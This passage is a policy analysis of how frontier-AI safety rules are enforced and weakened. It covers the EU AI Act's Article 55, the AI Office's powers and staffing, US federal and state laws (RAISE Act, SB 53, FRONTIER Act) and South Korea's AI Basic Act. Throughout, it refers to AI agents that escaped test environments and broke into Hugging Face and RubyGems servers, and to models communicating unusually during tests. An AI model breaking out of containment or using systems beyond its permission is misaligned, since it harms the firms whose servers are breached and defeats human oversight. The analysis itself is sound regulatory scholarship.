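The closest thing to an official evaluation is the work of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The EU could learn a good deal from these tests about the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. But ENISA is not the AI Office, and the Commission has not presented the tests as an evaluation under Article 92.

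### New ways to hear about breaches

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler.

Under Article 89(2), companies that build on models can use a complaints channel to allege that a provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). If the complaint leads to proceedings and the Commission wants to close them without a fine, it must first hear the complainant. However, these companies are most likely to notice poor documentation, and many will hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

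The whistleblower tool is more relevant to catastrophic risk. The summer's incidents began inside test environments, where only employees and contractors could see them. According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communication between models during tests in May, but the company let the training continue. If that account is right, an employee with a safe way to contact the AI Office could have alerted it about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. But in May the office could only have asked OpenAI about it informally.

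### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The agents escaped during tests, and some may have run on models that no customer could use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes before release. Lawyers disagree, as Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reported.

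The narrow reading starts from the definitions in Article 3, which Huxiu sets out. They exclude models still in research or development, and they make a company a provider only when it places a model on the EU market. On this reading, a company has no duties for a model it has never released, however dangerous.

Article 2(8) supports the narrow reading because it excludes pre-release research, testing and development from the whole Act. Its exception for testing in real-world conditions probably does not cover an agent that broke into another company's servers, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins.

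Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. He saw no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

The Commission takes the broad reading. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate each model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this reading some support because it expressly includes risks from developing a model. The duty to notify the Commission of a second-tier model can also arise before release. A duty to protect a model's weights would make little sense if it began only at release, since the weights could be stolen before then.

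The two readings can be reconciled if the duties cover a model's entire life, including its development, but only when the provider has placed it on the EU market or later does so. A model that never leaves the company would stay outside the Act. This third reading gives effect to both the definitions and the word "development" in Article 55, and it seems the most defensible of the three.

The Commission's case would then depend largely on which model each agent ran on. If the model was already on sale in Europe, the Act applied during the test. If the provider released it later, the Commission could examine the test as part of the model's development. If it was an experiment the provider later abandoned, the Commission would have a much harder case. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which of the companies' model versions were available in the EU.

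The same problem lasts longer for models that a company uses only internally, because they may never go on sale. The Commission's guidelines cover only some internal use, and an agent that helps researchers design experiments might fall outside them even though it could break out of a test environment.

Even if the Act does apply, the Commission can't withdraw or recall a model that is not on the market, though it could still demand information, order safeguards or impose a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can also say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and now uses another. He suggests that regulators specify what safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider has dealt with a safety problem.

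Pandit also suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the code, such as reassessing their risks after a serious incident. This may be the Commission's easiest route, because it wouldn't have to prove that the Act covered the model that escaped. Both companies sell second-tier models in the EU, so the Commission can ask whether their security and risk management are good enough for those models, and use the break-ins as evidence.

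That would leave the legal question open for any company that never sells its most dangerous model. The Court of Justice will probably be able to settle the question only if the Commission makes a formal decision and a provider challenges it. As long as the Commission relies on questions and dialogue, companies can keep planning on the narrow reading.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

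*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. Roughly the same number of companies received the copyright questions.

A rough calculation suggests that 36 people could do some serious testing but not much else. If a full evaluation covers the four named risks and three people spend 20 business days on each, it takes 240 person-days. Thirty-six people working 220 days a year provide 7,920 person-days, so ten such evaluations would take about 30% of the unit's time. The unit could evaluate the most worrying second-tier models, but not all of them.

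Staff numbers alone therefore don't explain why the Commission had not announced an evaluation by December. Other limits may matter more. Staff need secure computers, tools for eliciting a model's capabilities, and experience with frontier models. An unexpected incident, such as a break-in, could also pull them away from planned tests. New work supervising chatbots and other systems under the Omnibus may require the same specialists.

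Outside experts could fill part of the gap. The Commission can keep a standing list of them and appoint members of its scientific panel without a new selection each time. This would add skills faster than hiring, but the office would still need enough in-house expertise to judge the experts' work.

Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office already has the legal powers it needs. He told Soares that the Commission must give it the political backing, resources and expertise "to act immediately". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the information requests were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

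In the open letter to EU leaders mentioned earlier, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, two members of the European Parliament and other signatories call for the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their training compute and test results, Uuk reports.

The request for independent checks is the more important of the two, because answers to the Commission's questions depend on the provider's word. Access under Article 92 would let officials repeat a sample of the provider's tests and compare the results. If the Commission's testers got a model to complete a dangerous task that the provider had reported it failed, officials would have reason to doubt the rest of the model report.

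Training compute is harder to verify. Officials can't tell from a finished model how many operations its training took, so they would have to check records of chip use, electricity or spending. The AI Office can obtain those records through an information request, but it needs someone who can judge whether the figures are plausible.

### The case for starting cooperatively

The Commission rejects the claim that it is failing to act. When a journalist asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the development of frontier models, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Regnier told reporters that month that the Act was "fully enforced". He also said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that recalls were possible in extreme cases. In October Virkkunen said the Commission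 was ready to take all necessary steps.

The Commission has so far only asked model providers questions, so calling the law "fully enforced" is an exaggeration. But it has good reasons to start with questions. Companies tend to share more with a regulator when they aren't preparing for a court case, and the AI Office needs information about how frontier developers work. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative, and a sudden switch to fines could have ended exchanges that were producing useful information.

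The Commission also has to win its first case. No court has interpreted Article 55, and the dispute over testing gives providers a serious defence. If the Commission fined a company hastily and the Court of Justice annulled the decision, other providers would have good reason to resist its next order. Spending a few months collecting evidence would do less harm to enforcement than an annulment.

These arguments weaken with time. The Commission found that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered too little about the incidents, so cooperation has already left officials without some of the information they needed. The models also keep improving while officials read the replies. If the pace estimated from METR's older data still held, the length of coding tasks that models can complete would have roughly doubled between the first requests and early December.

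The Commission doesn't need proof of a breach before it evaluates a model, because evaluations are a way to gather evidence. A provider that has complied loses little except staff time. The Commission could evaluate one or two frontier models while its lawyers work on the question of unreleased ones. This would also let it use its power to order safeguards, which it currently cannot do.

So far, enforcement is better described as slow than as absent. The Commission has asked relevant questions, followed up when the answers were inadequate and reportedly prepared formal investigations. If it has evaluated no frontier model and opened no proceedings by the summer of 2027, a year after its powers began, it will be hard to argue that the rules are being enforced.

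The choice of a first case will affect how other companies behave. OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face, and a large fine for that incident could discourage other developers from reporting theirs. Fining a company for failing to report would encourage reporting, which makes the RubyGems case attractive. However, the report in that case was due before the Commission could impose fines. If it looks too risky to argue that the breach of the reporting duty continued after 2 August, the next unreported incident would make a better first case.

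## Repeal, amendment and pre-emption in the United States, and South Korea's grace period

The EU has so far kept the wording of its duties for frontier models, while similar American rules have been less stable. A president cancelled a reporting duty in a day, and New York's governor required a state law to be rewritten before she would sign it. The federal government has spent more than a year trying to pre-empt California's law. South Korea kept its law as written but delayed the fines.

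### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its official text is the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government:

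- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- how the model performed in safety tests, and what they had done about the results.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

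President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended all these duties. He did not need anyone else's agreement to revoke it. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to require quarterly reports, but had not issued a final version. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to publish a proposed repeal and consider comments first.

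The order had required companies only to report, so a developer could tell the government that its model had failed a safety test and release it anyway. But officials would have had early warning of a large training run, before the model existed.

### What replaced the reports

The government kept some access to models through voluntary testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In June 2026 officials reportedly told the center to pause its public reports on these tests while the administration set up a new system (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

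That system comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release.

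In one respect this goes further than Biden's order, which required companies to hand over their own test results. Government testers who can use a model themselves may find something the company missed. But a developer can refuse, and a model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not meet the new definition.

Outsiders can't check how well the framework works because the White House decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). At a meeting in early August, officials showed companies the final version but did not let them copy or photograph it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework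 was still unpublished on 10 September.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. It includes independent audits and stronger internal controls, but Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment does not let the government fine a company that skips its audit.

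### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after agreeing with legislators to replace much of the text. She signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026.

New York governors routinely agree to sign a bill instead of vetoing it if lawmakers promise to amend it straight away (New York Law Journal, 2025). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a governor who objects to a bill has a strong bargaining position.

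Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite, and the two sides seemed deadlocked, according to City & State New York (2025). Legislative leaders then got some of what she had removed restored. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

| Subject | Text passed in June 2025 | Amended text |
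|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Models and companies covered | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million in computing | Models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
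| Start | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |
| State rulemaking | None | By the Department of Financial Services |

The penalties and the revenue threshold in the table come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the original scope comes from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

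The loss of the ban is the most important change, because it was the only provision that would have made it illegal to release a model simply for being too dangerous. Under the amended law, a large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety plan, but it decides how demanding that plan is.

Hochul justified the change in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". "Unreasonable risk" is vague, and a company might not know whether it had broken the law until a court decided, but courts routinely apply similar standards in negligence cases. The amendments also gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so legislators could have kept the ban and let the department define its scope.

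The new revenue threshold favours young companies with rich investors. Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion, spent $1 billion on training and earned $100 million from customers last year. It would have counted as a large developer under the June text, but under the amended text it avoids the heaviest duties, although its model may be as dangerous as a competitor's.

The tenfold cut in penalties probably matters less than it appears to, because the original penalties were already small for a frontier developer. If a developer has a one-in-ten chance of being caught concealing an incident, the expected fine falls from $1 million to $100,000. If reporting the incident would cost $5 million, concealing it is cheaper under either penalty.

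The amended law keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline and largely follows California's definitions. In California, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it results in death or injury. A thief could therefore copy a model months before the duty to report applied, whereas the EU's code of practice requires signatories to report such a theft within five days.

The final law also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protection that appeared in earlier drafts, as MultiState notes. But it charges large developers to help pay for oversight. The new rulemaking power could later make the duties stricter or looser without another vote in the legislature.

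Judged by the five questions set out earlier, the rewrite required less of developers, covered fewer of them, gave them more time and lowered the penalties for noncompliance. It strengthened only the arrangements for checking compliance. These changes greatly weakened the text that both houses had approved, although New York still has a frontier-safety law and most states do not.

### California's law

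New York modelled its amendments on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the EU's rules cover only in part. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

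SB 53 relies mostly on public disclosure. It does not require an outside evaluation or let the state stop a release. But it is a binding law in the state where several leading developers have their headquarters, so companies that want lighter rules have a reason to seek federal pre-emption.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

*Pre-emption* means that a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can pre-empt state laws by statute, but a president can't do so by executive order alone. The president can still put financial pressure on states and ask courts to strike down their laws.

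The first major attempt at federal pre-emption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* describes the vote as a rejection of broad pre-emption. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that by November Republican leaders in the House were considering trying again through the annual defence bill. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" that month, but Congress passed the defence bill without one.

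On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that states with "onerous" laws could also lose some federal broadband money. Lawsuits are a slow way to overturn state AI laws, because the department must persuade a court that each one conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. A victory against one state's law might not affect a differently worded law in another state.

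The threat may still discourage states from passing new laws. The administration also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Such pressure can stop a bill before it becomes a law that courts could review.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability and to avoid creating a new federal regulator (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026)). Later proposals offered more federal regulation in return for overriding state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft in June that would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*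 (2026)). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party.

Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would trade

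The FRONTIER Act is the best test of pre-emption because it would replace state rules with fairly demanding federal ones. The table compares California's law with the July bill, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's safety framework | Published and followed | The same, with federal minimum requirements |
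| Outside checks | Not required | Yearly compliance audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers |
| Theft of model weights | Reported if it causes death or injury | Reported in any case |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders for up to 90 days, renewable |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
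| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision |

The largest developers would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. It could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The power over internal use would settle a question that is still open in the EU, where a company can argue that the law does not cover a model it never sells.

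The bill has several weak points. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuous outside assessment. The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very profitable model might justify a risk that a less useful one would not. A reasonable assessor could also weigh benefits that go mainly to the developer's customers against a danger to everyone else.

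The threshold rules are more worrying in the long run. The bill sets the initial threshold at 10^26 operations, and the responsible official could raise it by regulation, but the summary describes no power to lower it. As training becomes more efficient and dangerous abilities need less computation, the official could exempt more models but would need Congress to cover dangerous ones that fall below the threshold. The initial threshold may already be too high, since Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train.

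### The case for one national rule

The usual argument for pre-emption is that companies can't operate under fifty sets of rules. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in a discussion covered by Broadband Breakfast that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time. Developers normally release one model nationwide, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote for its legislators.

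The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is still small. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and a company can meet both incident deadlines with one system that reports incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in danger. The patchwork argument for federal pre-emption is stronger for the hundreds of state proposals on subjects such as hiring, chatbots and health care, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

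Industry estimates of the savings also cover state AI rules in general. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that a ten-year pause in these rules would save the federal government $600 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). The estimate assumes cheaper procurement and extra tax revenue from a productivity boom. Even if those assumptions hold, the estimate doesn't show that California's requirement to publish safety frameworks costs the country much.

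A better argument is that the federal government has intelligence agencies that know how foreign states try to steal models, and laboratories with expertise in nuclear and biological weapons. It can also handle classified test results and coordinate an emergency response across state lines. California could give itself the power to block releases, but it would struggle to judge whether a model's help with a pathogen was serious. If Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act and enforced it, the public would probably be safer than under SB 53 alone.

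### The case for state rules

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, told Tech Brew that states should step in if Congress isn't solving the problem (*Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, 2025). He described the campaign of late 2025 as "a push to ban states from doing anything" rather than a push for a federal standard. That was a fair description of a moratorium with no federal duties attached, but it is less fair to the 2026 bills.

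State laws also make AI rules harder to roll back because no single official can undo them all. The president ended the 2023 federal reporting duties with one signature. If federal law displaced SB 53 and a later administration chose not to enforce the federal rules, developers would face no binding American safety duty that anyone enforced. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general enforce its transparency and verification duties, but they could not issue emergency orders or write stricter rules.

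Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to pre-emption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Copying California's whistleblower protections would easily fix the reporting problem, but pre-emption is harder to fix because companies' support for the bill may depend on it.

A sensible compromise would keep state duties in force until the federal ones apply. The July bill gives officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing rules for verifiers. If state duties ended when the bill became law, developers could have less supervision than before for at least six months, and longer if officials missed their deadline. Congress could also let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, but this would give companies much less of the uniformity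 they want.

### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026, starting in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive but thinks the election result could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Pre-emption without strong federal duties now looks unlikely because the new majority can refuse to bring such a bill to a vote. But it can't easily pass a strict law, since most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and Trump can veto any that pass. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued in June that pre-emption would need a bipartisan deal even with Republicans in charge of Congress, and divided government strengthens that argument.

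Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027. Each additional state law gives companies another reason to want a national standard, but also adds to the laws Congress would have to displace to create one.

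### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces it, announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

Most of the act concerns AI products and support for industry, but Article 32 covers the most powerful systems. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The implementing decree applies these duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

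The ministry had a good reason for the grace period, because the government finished the decree only shortly before the law took effect, and a small company could hardly have prepared for details it had not seen. The ministry chose the grace period itself, whereas the EU's statute set a fixed end to its year without fines. The ministry said the period would last "at least" a year, so it can extend it without asking the National Assembly.

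The delay in fines makes little difference to frontier developers. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which wouldn't influence a company that spends billions on computing. Under the act, if a company breaches the safety duty, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

The ministry also said it would limit investigations during the grace period to exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. This matters more than the fines because the ministry would have little chance of noticing that a developer's system for detecting incidents was poor until somebody was hurt. Large companies might still fear the embarrassment of a public order, but only if officials look for problems.

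### Who had to agree, and how long it took

| Change | Who had to agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the 2023 reporting duties | The president | One day, under fifteen months after Biden signed the order |
| Rewriting the RAISE Act | The governor and both houses of the legislature | About nine months from the first vote to the signed amendments |
| Displacing SB 53 by federal law | Both houses of Congress and the president | Not achieved about 17 months after the Senate's 99–1 vote |
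| South Korea's grace period | The responsible ministry | In place from the day the law took effect |

The changes that needed one actor came fastest, and the one that needs both houses of Congress and the president has not happened. The number of actors explains only part of the difference. New York's rewrite also needed two houses and an executive, but the governor could threaten to veto the entire law, which gave legislators a reason to settle. The EU's 2026 amendments took about eight months, under pressure from an approaching deadline. Congress has faced no such deadline over SB 53.

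Rules can also change faster when no one has to amend the statute. South Korea's ministry could suspend fines quickly because the duties stayed in the statute, and it can start imposing them just as quickly. Trump's repeal is nearly as easy to reverse. The Defense Production Act still exists, so a future president could order companies to report their training runs again on the first day in office, and the next president could cancel that order.

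## Which duties are easiest to weaken

The number of people who must agree to a change affects how fast it happens, but not which rules people try to change. New York's governor and legislators dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, although they could have dropped either. Political scientists who study what happens to laws after enactment can help explain such choices.

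### Why some reforms last

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) uses six American cases to examine why some praised reforms endure and others don't. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes these reforms as changes made for the general public, without support from powerful interest groups and often against politicians' own incentives. Article 55 fits this description well. It benefits everyone a catastrophe might harm, while its costs fall on about 5 to 15 companies.

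Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the network of interests that controlled a field, transform institutions and create *positive feedback*, which gives people new reasons to defend the reforms. For example, a company that has spent heavily on meeting a rule may not want legislators to exempt its rivals. Patashnik also rejects the view that reforms inevitably fall to special interests. Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's programme to reform government, writes in *Reinventing Reform* that leaders are often out of power before their reforms produce results.

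Rules can weaken without being repealed. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) uses the term "drift" for what happens when people deliberately leave a rule unchanged while circumstances change. Its example is the American minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress votes to raise it. How far a rule drifts depends on how sensitive it is to changing circumstances, whether it was designed to be updated, and how easily opponents can block an update. The AI Act's compute threshold is very sensitive to better training methods. The Act provides for updates to the threshold, but either Parliament or the Council can block one.

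*Conversion* happens when people redirect a rule to a purpose its drafters did not intend. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but companies persuaded federal courts to apply it to labour unions. The code of practice is meant to put Article 55 into effect, but AI providers could convert it by treating it as proof that they need do nothing more.

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's 2005 book *Beyond Continuity* also describes *layering*, in which legislators add new rules beside old ones until the additions change how the whole system works. The Omnibus could become an example if supervising chatbots takes up the time of staff who used to supervise models. Mahoney and Thelen point out in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that gradual changes like these can be very significant in their own right.

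### Scoring the duties

None of these works offers a checklist, but together they suggest five marks of a duty that is easy to weaken:

1. It sits in a document that is easy to change.
2. Its cost falls on a few well-organised companies.
3. Its benefit is spread thinly and hard to see.
4. Few outsiders can tell whether a company meets it.
5. No established group defends it.

The table ranks the duties by their value for preventing catastrophes. A duty scores 0 for each mark that is absent, 1 for each that is partly present and 2 for each that is clearly present. The scores are judgements, and weighting the marks equally is arbitrary, so a difference of one point in the totals means little.

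| Duty | Easy to change | Few firms pay | Benefit hard to see | Hard to check | No defenders | Total | Who could weaken it most easily, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | The provider, by rewriting its own framework |
| Outside evaluation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Drafters convened by the AI Office, in a revised code that the Commission then assesses |
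| Security of model weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | The same drafters, or the AI Office by accepting a low security goal |
| The provider's own model evaluation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | The AI Office, by not questioning poor tests |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | The AI Office, by not pursuing late reports |
| Technical documentation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | The Commission, by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
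| Training summary and copyright policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | The AI Office, by shortening its template |

The duties that matter most for safety are also the easiest to weaken, partly because when a duty prevents a catastrophe, nobody can point to the people it saved. Copyright duties, by contrast, have authors and publishers to defend them, and anyone can check whether a company has published the summary of its training data.

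Outside evaluation would be the easiest duty to remove. Article 55 doesn't mention it, so the drafters could drop it from the next version of the code without changing the law. The duty costs providers little money, but it gives outsiders access to unreleased models and can delay a launch. Evaluators know whether they had enough time and access, but confidentiality terms may stop them from telling anyone. Because the duty brings them work, they have a reason to defend it, but there are few of them, and some depend on the same providers for contracts.

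*Risk assessment and mitigation* has the same total but is more likely to be weakened in practice than repealed. Only Parliament and the Council can repeal it, but each provider defines its own risk tiers and can redefine them. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can guide a novice through most of the steps in making a pathogen, and the provider changes "most" to "all". A model that can explain nine steps out of ten would then no longer need the safeguards. The AI Office would receive the new framework and could object, but the public might see only a summary.

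*Security* gets a lower score for cost because companies want to protect their own property anyway. Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies are also likely to support the duty, though they have no formal role in setting the code's standard. The duty scores 2 for checking because outsiders can't tell good security from bad until something is stolen, and a skilled thief may leave no trace. The duty is most likely to weaken through drift, as real attackers become much more capable than those the code requires companies to stop.

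*Incident reporting* is harder to weaken because incidents have victims. Hugging Face had its own reasons to find out what OpenAI's agents had done, and outside researchers made the RubyGems incident public. Near misses have no victims and usually no outside witnesses, so a separate duty to report them would score about 8. This may help explain why the code's drafters barely included one.

Raising the compute threshold by delegated act would exempt more models from all the duties in the first five rows of the table, because those duties apply only to second-tier models.

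### How well the scores fit events

Anyone who chooses features to identify easily weakened duties today already knows what has happened since 2024, so a good fit with those events would prove little. Several events do fit. The code's drafters dropped the common scale for unacceptable risk, several companies weakened their own promises to pause, and New York gave up its ban. These changes all concern the duty to act on risk, whereas the drafters gave incident reporting firm deadlines.

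Outside evaluation and large-scale discrimination are exceptions. Outside evaluation has one of the highest scores, but the final code's requirements for it are stronger than the second draft's. Large-scale discrimination was dropped from the list of compulsory risks, even though civil society groups and the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wanted to keep it there.

The Omnibus is the most important exception. Business groups had asked for a pause in the whole Act, and the Commission reopened it, but EU legislators did not change the duties in Article 55, whose costs fall on few companies. Most of the duties they softened had costs spread across many companies. One was the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which applied to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. In the preamble, legislators justified this change partly by the burden on smaller enterprises.

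Organised support did not always protect a duty either. Trade unions care about dangerous machinery, but the Omnibus still moved it out of the Act's main high-risk regime. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake, leaving no record of why. The Commission has until August 2028 to write safeguards for such cases into the machinery rules. In the meantime, manufacturers can follow technical standards, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that legislation does not guarantee.

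These exceptions suggest a correction to the second mark. Politicians promote simplification packages by their total savings, and relieving 5 to 15 very large companies would add almost nothing to that figure and be hard to present as help for small business. A duty that covers few companies is therefore safer in open legislation. It is more at risk in a drafting group or a private conversation with the regulator, where the public is not watching and a few companies with specialist staff can have more influence.

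The Commission also has reason to keep these duties, since it alone enforces them. Patashnik associates this kind of institutional change with lasting reform. Other bodies now have a stake too. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests, on incidents and the automation of AI research. The chair and vice-chair of the scientific panel discussed how the panel and the Forum could work together. Members of both bodies would notice if officials quietly stopped enforcing Article 55.

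Parliament and the Council approved the Omnibus in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the summer's break-ins can't explain why the duties survived. But the break-ins did increase the pressure to enforce the duties, as the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" alongside Russian attacks and soaring energy prices.

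This is strong evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the table. Incidents make a duty's benefit visible, and a politician who proposed cutting Article 55 in 2027 would have to explain why, so soon after AI agents had broken into several companies. But the effect may be uneven. Break-ins strengthen the case for security and incident reporting more than the case for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, because no comparable event has drawn attention to that risk. Public interest also fades, and AI companies will still be lobbying in five years.

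### The next openings

Several scheduled reviews will give both sides a chance to reopen the rules:

| Date | Event | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2027 | Report on the Digital Fitness Check | Ideas for simplifying EU digital law |
| Around summer 2027 | Review of the code of practice | Outside evaluation, deadlines, security standard |
| 2027 | Digital transformation package | Not yet clear |
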